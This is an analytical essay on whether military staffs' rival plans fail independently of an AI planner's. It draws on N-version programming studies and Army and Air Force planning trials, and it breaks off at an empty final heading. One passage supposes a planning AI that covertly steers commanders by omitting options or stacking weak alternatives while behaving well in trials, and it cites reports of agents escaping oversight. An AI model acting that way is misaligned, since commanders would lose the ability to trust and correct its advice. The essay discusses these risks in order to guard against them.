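# Are the alternatives a military staff writes independent of its AI planner?

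## What it would mean for a rival plan to be independent

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence in their headquarters to summarise orders, describe the situation and draft plans. Such software is an AI planner, whether it writes the plan or only the analysis behind it. A human commander still chooses the plan. One proposed safeguard is for officers to write at least one plan of their own, a rival option, so that the commander is not limited to the options the machine lists. The rival option is useful if it can be right where the machine is wrong. Officers who work from the machine's data, doctrine and account of the problem may repeat its omissions in their own words.

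Suppose a division has orders to seize a town on the far side of a river within three days. Its AI planner produces three candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. The first is an assault crossing north of the town, the second is a wider crossing to the south, and the third is a helicopter landing on the far bank with a link-up by road. The staff, the officers who plan for the commander, writes a fourth, with a feint in the north and the real crossing at night in the south. The commander reads all four and asks what the fourth adds.

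The chief of staff can truthfully reply that people wrote the fourth plan and that it differs from the other three. But all four plans send fuel and ammunition across the same highway bridge, because the terrain database rates that bridge for loaded trucks. The rating predates a flood that cracked one of the piers, so the fourth plan would run out of fuel on the second day, just like the others.

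### From the order to the decision

Military staffs plan in a set sequence. The US Army's version is the military decision-making process, which the Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still names as the primary planning process for division staffs. When an order arrives from the headquarters above, the staff begins mission analysis. It works out its tasks, its limits and the assumptions it has to make, and it writes a problem statement, a short account of what the force has to solve. The staff develops courses of action only after this analysis. It then tests each one in a wargame against the enemy's likely moves, compares them and brings them to the commander, who picks one.

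Alongside this, the staff assesses the ground and the enemy, a process soldiers call intelligence preparation of the battlefield. It ends in a list of things the enemy may do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that friendly plans depend heavily on that list. A poor forecast of the enemy therefore carries over into the manoeuvre plans based on it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns staffs more generally that early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

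AI now reaches most of these steps in the US forces. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon, supplies much of the information that planners start from by combining intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application when it opened the system to every command under an agreement of 1 October. The Coast Guard is now pursuing Maven too (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026).

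Users can weigh response options inside Maven (ExecutiveGov, 2026), and units build summarising tools on top of it. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built one that condenses State Department cables and another that summarises the previous 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds. This account is second-hand, from The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which relays an interview with the command's data and AI chief.

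Agent Network, which the Pentagon (now styled the Department of War) launched in June 2026, goes further and drafts options. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's January 2026 AI strategy says the project extends "from campaign planning through execution", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says its tasks include recommending courses of action. Officials stress that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. The announcements describe what the project is intended to do but report no results.

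GenAI.mil, the department's general platform for commercial models, has many more users than either. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there around the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and in September officials reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people count as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Most of this use presumably has little to do with war plans, but a planner can use the platform to summarize a long order.

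### Plans that differ and fail together

Before a staff compares courses of action it screens them. The Army keeps its rules for this in FM 5-0, which the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* introduced, on its return in 2022, as a dedicated planning manual. The Marine Corps applies the same five tests. As the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines them, a plan must be:

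- feasible: it accomplishes the mission with the time, space and resources available;
- acceptable: it is worth the cost;
- suitable: it accomplishes the task and purpose;
- distinguishable: it differs from the other plans;
- complete: it addresses all the tasks.

The Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* describes a second round, in which the commander sets further criteria such as speed, risk or logistical support.

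The four river plans pass, and they cross in different places, by different means and at different hours. The feasibility test should catch the problem with the bridge but doesn't, because the officer who checks the convoy route looks the bridge up in the same database the AI planner used. The distinguishability test also misses it, because comparing the plans with one another can't reveal an assumption they all share.

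A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base illustrates the limits of a good score on such tests. According to War on the Rocks, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute with a viability rating of 97 per cent, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. "Viable" meant that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the composition of the force. But the vendor had first normalised the data, cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material, and the rating does not measure whether this preparation lost anything that mattered. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the options unworkable. This is decent evidence that people can see what the software misses, at least when they have knowledge from another source.

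The chief of staff's two answers were about authorship and content, but the commander needs the plans' errors to be independent. Learning that the machine's plan has gone wrong should not make it more likely that the staff's plan has too. Plans can easily be independent in one of these ways without being independent in the others. A single author can produce very different plans, as the AI planner did with its northern, southern and helicopter options. People and software can write different plans that share an error, as happened with the bridge. Two staffs who never met and used separate sources may arrive at the same plan, and their agreement is useful evidence because the most likely reason for it is that the plan suits the facts. A rule that every rival option must look different would discard this evidence.

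Planners have correlated errors when they err together more often than their separate error rates predict. Even a modest correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second plan, because it sharply raises the chance that both plans fail.

### What counts as an error

All of this assumes that somebody can tell when a plan is wrong, but there is no definitive standard to check it against. Outcomes are an unreliable guide because a poor plan may succeed against a weak enemy and a sound one may fail through bad luck. Nobody can rerun the operation with the option the commander rejected. Ratings by other officers are a little better than outcomes, though the raters tend to have attended the same schools as the planners.

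A narrower, workable standard is whether the plan missed something that could have been found. It may miss a constraint, such as a line in the higher order that forbids artillery fire near the town's hospital, or rest on a false assumption, such as a wrong rating for the bridge. It may also overlook something the enemy can do. For example, every river plan might treat the water level as fixed when the enemy holds a dam upstream. Reviewers can check a constraint against the order and an assumption against the ground without settling which plan was best. Enemy options are harder to check because the list of conceivable ones is endless, so a fair reviewer would count only those the enemy had the means to carry out at the time. When the machine and the staff both miss one of these things, they have a shared blind spot.

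### How a human plan comes to depend on the machine

A staff's rival plan can lose independence from the AI planner through shared data, shared doctrine and training, a shared problem statement, or seeing the AI's answer. Any one of these can reduce independence without the others.

The bridge is a case of shared data, and official policy is to share more. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven gives everyone from the forward operator to the president a "single-pane-of-glass", and that a second system, the War Data Platform, serves as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). In October the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer described the same ambition for supply data (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026).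 The motive is reasonable, since Stanley recalls analysts swivelling between eight disconnected screens and credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). But when two systems disagree about a bridge, somebody has a reason to go and look at it, and merging them removes that reason. It also means that an enemy's decoys and spoofed signals, which War on the Rocks names as a way to deceive an AI-dependent headquarters, would mislead the software and the officers at once.

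People can keep using bad numbers even when they distrust them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts how American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors, and how the military still used the count to measure progress. According to the history it cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

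Doctrine, a force's official teaching on how to plan and fight, can also make the two plans alike, though more slowly. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is moving a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents into GenAI.mil, and the officers who will check the output learned their trade from some of the same texts. Older planning software often contained little besides doctrine. Park and colleagues describe rule-based systems that developers built from doctrinal rules and expert knowledge. Doctrine is drawn from past wars, and Gallitelli, following Clausewitz, argues that forecasts based on past experience cannot predict when an enemy will act unconventionally. He cites Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022 as events that are hard to forecast this way. If a staff's plan and a machine's plan both assume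 that the enemy will fight by the textbook, both will be wrong when it doesn't, even if each was written without access to the other. Keeping the officers away from the software does not fix this, because two human staffs from the same college have the same problem.

A rival plan can also depend on the AI planner through the problem statement. Suppose higher headquarters wanted the town only because a road through it would let another division pass, and the AI planner's summary reduced this to "seize the town within three days". Nobody who reads only the summary will propose opening a different road. Framing means deciding what the problem is, which facts are relevant and what limits apply, and it happens before there are any options to compare. The U.S. Army has long treated it as work for commanders. The 2010 edition of its *FM 5-0*, since superseded, introduced a practice called design,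 which produces a narrative that leaders can use to explain a mission's context to superiors and subordinates. Park and colleagues propose using a language model at this stage, to interpret the operational plan during mission analysis. A brigade at Fort Polk drew every arrow on the map by hand after AI had summarised its problem, but a staff that works this way can still inherit the AI's framing.

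Last, the officers may see the machine's answer before they write their own. Anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen on later judgement, can turn the fourth plan into a variation on the other three. The demand for a distinguishable plan can have the same effect, because what officers write still depends on the machine's plans if they set out to differ from them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, adds to the problem. War on the Rocks reports that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology have documented how little a "human in the loop" protects when the interface nudges users towards deference. If the software needs a minute and the staff needs nineteen, the machine's options will be available first unless somebody deliberately holds them back, which is cheap compared with adding a second set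 of sensors.

### Mistakes and steering

The AI planner in the river case erred by accident. Software could also systematically frame problems to serve an end its users did not choose, because of how its developers trained it or because an enemy tampered with it. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* gives some reason to take this seriously. It mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, but it also quotes the head of Army Cyber Command, who said in October that none of his own agents had strayed. Neither the incidents nor his statement concerns a planning system, so for military planners such framing remains a possibility to guard against, and the article gives no example of it.

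A staff that shares half of the machine's inputs will still catch some of its accidental errors, and trials on past exercises can estimate how many. A planner that steers the commander's choice would put its errors where reviewers are least likely to look. It could do this without a false statement, by leaving out an option or setting a favoured plan beside two weak ones, and it might behave well in every trial. A partly dependent rival plan could be worth very little against such a planner, because whoever controls the problem statement has already limited what the human plan can contain. The rival plan might even do harm if the commander takes its presence as proof that someone has checked the machine's work.

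In both cases, a rival plan helps to the extent that it draws on something the AI planner neither supplied nor shaped. An engineer who inspects the bridge in person would expose a stale database entry and a doctored one equally well, but someone on the staff has to think to send the engineer.

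## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Nobody can grade military plans by the thousand, so it is hard to test whether a staff that works separately and never sees the AI planner's output would make errors independent of the planner's. Computer programs are easier to grade, and software engineers have argued over the same question for decades. In the 1970s, some of them proposed that several teams should each write a critical program from one specification, without conferring. The system would run the finished versions side by side and act on the majority's answer. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. It is appealing because two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs, and fail independently, will fail together once in a million.

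Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether that multiplication is legitimate.

### A million radar cases

They gave one specification to nine computer science students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and each student wrote a program for it in Pascal. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program reads up to 100 radar reflections as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether a circle of a given radius can contain a set of reflections) and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. For each case, it produces 241 yes-or-no values, including the launch decision.

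The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could use any reference book. The specification came from an earlier experiment that had exposed its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to address them. Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

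All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson scored them against a twenty-eighth, the "gold" program, which had already run several million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. Knight and Leveson estimated that an unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, so a million cases would amount to about twenty years of operation.

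Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on 99 per cent. The average program failed on about seven cases in 10,000. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that independent programs with these failure rates would produce about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Exactly two programs failed in 551 of those cases, and eight failed in two of them.

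Their test measures how surprising that gap is. From the individual failure rates they worked out P, the chance that two or more independent versions fail on a given case. Over n cases the number of coincident failures, K, should then fall close to nP, and the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

expresses the distance between the two in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. The actual value was 100.51.

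Having students work on opposite coasts did not visibly reduce shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of the same cases. Version 20 failed on 936 cases in total, so the expected number of shared failures by chance was less than one.

### The faults that recurred

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used, so borderline cases came out wrong. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle the points form at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more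 than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

The authors attributed these mistakes to the programmers' misunderstanding of numerical analysis in one case and geometry in the other, not to a flaw in the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with the rest. When a questionnaire asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were "surprisingly similar".

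One explanation for the shared errors is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson offered a second explanation, that compilers and testing may catch unusual mistakes but miss common ones, because a common mistake often reflects a misconception the tester shares. If so, a staff that reviews its own alternative could improve the plan while making its remaining errors more like those in the AI's plan.

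### The critics and the reply

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the technique's originators, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results appeared.

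The critics' rival result came from a UCLA project in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Later testing found five more faults, again with one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so researchers should count how often versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA papers did not report. Two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had seen this in their own data, with faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code.

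Avizienis also blamed a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and he and Lyu called the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the 200-case check. As evidence, they pointed out that the students' programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent in one of Kelly's UCLA experiments. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because Kelly may have picked difficult inputs.

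The argument about scale bears more directly on planning. Avizienis and Lyu noted that the Knight-Leveson specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64, and inferred that the smaller problem left less room for diversity. Knight and Leveson had deliberately kept theirs short and left out every hint about method. They thought the UCLA designs were "for all practical purposes, identical" because the specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results. A headquarters makes a similar choice when it decides how much detail to put in its planning guidance.

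Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the same error, so versions that fail in different ways should not count against it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system whose versions all disagree has no majority to act on, which is also a failure. Their reply is right for an interceptor, but when two wrong plans contradict each other, a commander's staff can at least investigate the contradiction.

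The reply is persuasive on the narrow point, because none of the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly then tested for it, using twenty programs written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. Both experiments relied on students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson had from the start limited their conclusion to the one application they used.

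### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gave a mathematical explanation before the journal paper came out. It models different teams writing programs without any contact. The model assumes a large population of teams that could do the job and a large collection of cases their programs might have to handle. The chance that a randomly chosen team fails on case x, written θ(x), is close to zero for an easy case and higher for a hard one.

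Now pick two teams at random. On one particular case x each fails with probability θ(x). The teams have no contact, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² across all cases, which mathematicians write E[θ²]. The variance of θ, written Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and its definition is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

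P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the average failure rate squared, which is how often two teams would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is added to this. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. In any real task some cases are surely harder than others, so even two teams that have never met will fail together more often than independence predicts.

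The derivation assumes that the teams fail independently on each case, so once the case is known, one team's failure gives no further information about the other. If the case is unknown, the failure is evidence that it is a hard one, and the second team is then more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show in *Modelling software design diversity* that after one failure, the chance that the second team also fails is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. A commander who learns that the machine's plan was wrong is usually in this position, with no separate measure of how hard the problem was.

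### A worked example

In an invented population, teams fail on 2 per cent of ordinary cases and 42 per cent of hard cases, which make up a tenth of the total. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42%, or 6 per cent. If their failures were independent, two teams would both fail in 6% × 6% of cases, or 0.36 per cent.

The true rate of joint failure is found by squaring the failure probability for each type of case, then averaging the results. Both teams fail with probability 0.02², or 0.0004, on ordinary cases and 0.42², or 0.1764, on hard ones. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.1764 = 0.018, so both teams fail in 1.8 per cent of cases, five times the prediction. The hard cases, a tenth of the total, account for 98 per cent of these joint failures.

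The second team therefore fails in 30 per cent of the cases where the first has failed (1.8 of every 6), because 70 per cent of the first team's failures are on hard cases, although only a tenth of all cases are hard. Someone who knew only that each team is right 94 per cent of the time would trust the second plan far too much when the first had failed.

### Teams that find different things hard

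In this example both teams come from one population, so they find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty function θA(x), and method B has θB(x). On a given case both teams fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over cases, as before, gives

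P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no tendency either way, and negative if A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller describe this as theoretically possible.

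Suppose the second team in the example has the same failure rates but finds a different tenth of the cases hard. On 80 per cent of cases, both teams fail 2 per cent of the time. On the other 20 per cent, one team fails 42 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. Joint failure falls to 0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0084 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent, which is a ninth of the earlier rate even though the second team is no more reliable than before.

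| The two teams | Both fail, per 10,000 cases | Second fails where the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same hard cases | 180 | 30% |
| Half of the hard cases shared | 100 | 17% |
| Independent failures | 36 | 6% |
| No hard cases shared | 20 | 3% |

Littlewood and Miller also show that using diverse methods lowers the chance of joint failure. For two methods, the square (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so the mixed pair's joint failure rate, E[θAθB], cannot exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²], the rates for two A teams and two B teams. But if method B is much worse than A, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two A teams, so a rival option from weak planners isn't necessarily a gain just because they think differently.

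### What a dependent second version is worth

Extra versions can still help when their errors are correlated. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used the Knight-Leveson data to compare single programs with groups of three that vote. The average single program failed about 698 times in a million and the average trio about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the average trio would have failed about once in a million. Some trios were also considerably less reliable than some single programs.

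These figures don't show that a second version is the best use of the effort. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are a better use of resources than one excellent version, and that the advantage grows as versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for the second claim in the Knight-Leveson data but the reverse in NASA's. Voting cut failures only by about half where NASA's programs were most reliable, but 64-fold in one of the conditions where they failed most. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to test this, so the question remains open. A headquarters with a good AI planner faces the same question, because the officers who write a rival option could spend those hours checking the planner's assumptions instead.

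Eckhardt and Lee also warn that if more than half of all teams would fail on some case, each extra version makes a wrong majority on that case more likely. Five staffs from the same college may all back one plan only because they share a mistaken belief.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and researchers have used these models to revisit the old question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification, word for word, to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case test like the original one and were then tested on a million random cases.

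More than half of the versions, 27, never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently (z = 29.20). Many failures came from the same mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether a circle of a given size can contain three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several companies' products. Of the 146 pairs of failing versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

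Voting helped here as well, lowering the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Within each of the three languages, 419 is also the number of cases on which at least two versions failed together. The vote removed the errors peculiar to one version and left the shared ones. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the technique is useful, which is fair for the average trio. But none of the admitted versions from one system, OpenAI's Codex, failed at all, so a buyer who knew that would not have needed a vote.

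A broader experiment suggests which kinds of variety help. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They note that Shypula and colleagues had measured in 2025 how much such programs differ in structure and function, but not whether they fail together. About 66 per cent of pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, as did 72 per cent on extreme inputs, such as the largest size the problem allows.

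Nogueira and colleagues measured the gain from voting as a share of the gain that independent versions would have produced. Five versions from a single model achieved 24 per cent of that gain, and five from two or more models achieved 44 per cent. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even though one set asked for unconventional or creative solutions. If this holds for plans, asking the AI planner for a bolder fourth option would add little independence, and using a second model would add more. However, the best pair of models was right 97 per cent of the time, while the better model in that pair was right 98 per cent of the time on its own.

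They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in sixteen different patterns, yet most had the same root cause. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the programs used only totals such as the grid's dimensions. The four river plans had a similar shared weakness, since they all relied on one bridge.

The experiment did not include the largest available models, and Nogueira and colleagues dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. The percentages may well differ for newer systems. Their baseline also treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so some of the excess may reflect variation in difficulty, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. For a headquarters, the larger limitation is that neither experiment compared programs written by people with programs written by machines.

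### From programs to plans

The mechanism also applies to planning staffs, because it requires only a task on which some cases are harder than others for everyone who attempts it. In the case of the cracked bridge, θ is close to one for both the AI planner and any officer who relies on the same database. Keeping the officers in another building changes neither value. An engineer's visit to the bridge lowers θ for the officers but not for the planner, which reduces the covariance.

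There is less evidence about the problem statement, which corresponds to the specification. Every version in the Knight-Leveson experiment and its 2026 replication was written from the same specification. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a common specification of causing common mistakes, but it identifies no published study of this. Kelly and Avizienis came close to testing it in the 1980s with three specifications in three notations, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three. The programming experiments therefore show that separate authors can fail together when they share a problem statement, but not how much would change if the statements were separate too.

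Other parts apply poorly to military planning. Because a plan has no correct output to check against, as a program does, reviewers have to count its omissions, and they will tend to overlook the ones they would have made themselves. Knight and Leveson faced a smaller version of this problem, because they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one. Estimating θ for a military problem would also require many staffs to work on it, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers can estimate θ even for software.

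A commander chooses between the machine's plan and the staff's rather than taking a vote. This is more like the two-version system that Littlewood and colleagues analyse, which works as long as one version is right. They assume that something always picks out the right answer. A commander may reject the sound plan and adopt the faulty one, so their formulas give only a lower bound on the failure rate.

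The models also assume that cases are drawn at random, as they were by the test programs, but an enemy has no reason to choose cases at random. In the worked example, an enemy who could recognise the hard tenth of cases and always attack there would raise joint failure from 1.8 to 17.6 per cent. If the two teams had different hard cases, the same enemy could raise it only from 0.2 to 0.84 per cent.

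## Human staffs and AI working separately from the same documents

Two sets of US military trials have compared people with AI on planning, whereas the programming experiments compared people with other people and software with other software. The Army held one trial at its Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, and the Air Force held a series in Las Vegas. The people and the AI worked from the same documents, but neither service has published how often they both missed the same thing.

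### Fourteen students and a team of two

Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the Army trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis the usual way, with minimal help from AI. They worked from the base order and its annexes, the commander's guidance and two Army manuals, FM 5-0 and FM 3-0. A team of two students built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and loaded them with the same kinds of material.

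The lead agent read everything and listed the tasks, constraints, assumptions, shortfalls and risks. An intelligence agent read only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and described the ground and the enemy. Another agent combined their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. The last agent wrote the briefing slides without access to the original documents, so it could not restore anything the others had dropped. The agents ran on "GPT-4.1 equivalents". A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote their instructions, which the article presents as a precaution against bias. GPT-4.1 was a year old when the article appeared, so newer models might well do better.

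The human staff took about five hours (the listed stages add up to five and a half). The pair took two hours and spent half of that time setting up the agents. If all fourteen students worked throughout, the staff used about 70 person-hours, compared with four for the pair.

Weist and Kepley put the AI's briefing at 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human one, where 100 per cent means an "exact match to human products". The figure rises to 90 per cent without the slides that depend on graphics. The intelligence products scored lowest, at 30 per cent, because the agent could describe a map overlay but couldn't draw it. Weist and Kepley don't say who did the scoring or compare the two briefings item by item.

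This scale fits poorly with some of the article's own findings. Its top score is for an exact match, so even an improvement on the students' work counts as a departure. Weist and Kepley judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'. They also credit the AI with exposing hidden assumptions, though they give no example. An assumption that the students had missed would have made the briefings less alike. The main omission they report, which they attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions, is the lack of risk assessments in the AI's briefing. This was noticeable because the students had covered risk. If both teams had left it out, the briefings would have matched on that point.

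Scoring an AI planner by the share of the staff's points it also finds can mislead. Suppose a careful reader could find 20 important points in an order, and the staff finds 16 of them. A planner that finds the same 16 scores 100 per cent, although four points go unnoticed. A second planner also finds 16 points, including the four the staff missed, but only 12 of them match the staff's. It scores 75 per cent, even though it and the staff together find all 20.

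Much of the agreement in the real trial was probably harmless, because an order states many of a unit's tasks outright and two competent readers should list the same ones. Agreement on assumptions or on the problem statement is harder to interpret, since both teams may have read the situation correctly or accepted the same mistake from the order.

### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force calls its trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, a two-week event in April 2025, operators worked with programmers on small planning tools, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025).

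In the second round, that summer, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Similar accuracy does not show whether the crews and the software failed on the same problems. If each had failed on six of 20, they could have failed on the same six or had none in common. The developers had also watched human crews at work before designing the tools, so human practice informed the software.

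The software made at least one reported error that an experienced operator would presumably avoid, which is a reason to expect some independence between people and software. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options were not viable. He gave the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

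The third round, in September, was the Nellis trial in which the AI's plans were rated 97 per cent viable and the people's 48 per cent. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with tools from six companies and an Air Force team. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, attributes the 97 per cent to the best of the tools and describes the 48 per cent as typical of human performance, so the figures compare the best machine with an ordinary crew. The release gives no scores for the other tools.

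Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave more caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators had to use unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. Ohlund confirmed that the company behind the best tool had prepared the data beforehand, and said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. War on the Rocks adds that a two-week sprint is far from a full deployment.

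People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of how well various missiles and jammers work. Ohlund said that the operators often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. The software is therefore unlikely to repeat a human error such as forgetting a missile's range. But a wrong range in the tables could mislead both the people and the software, and the evaluators could miss it too, like the bridge rating in the river example. The third round also tested the weather problem only in a limited way, because the simulation could not fully include weather and people added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

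The viability rates don't show whether the human and machine plans failed on the same problems. The 48 per cent is also a share of options, and a crew that offers one good option and two bad ones has still solved its problem. Even publishing the results for each problem might not settle the matter. Suppose the software and the crews each produced one plan for each of 100 problems. At the published rates, the software would fail on three problems and the crews on 52. If those failures were unrelated, there would still be about a one in seven chance that the crews had also failed on all three problems the software failed. Complete overlap would therefore be only weak evidence of dependence, and a useful test would need harder problems or many more of them.

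Later accounts give no overlap figures either. In May 2026 the Air Force combined several kinds of tool in a larger event, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes operators testing the software's logic and passing criticisms to the developers sitting behind them, so they were reviewing the machine's plans more than writing rival ones. The data for a comparison may exist, since Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that laboratory software assessed both the crews' baseline runs and their runs with the companies' tools. If the Air Force also kept what the tools produced on their own, it could look for problems on which the unaided crew and the tool both failed.

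### Estimating what both missed

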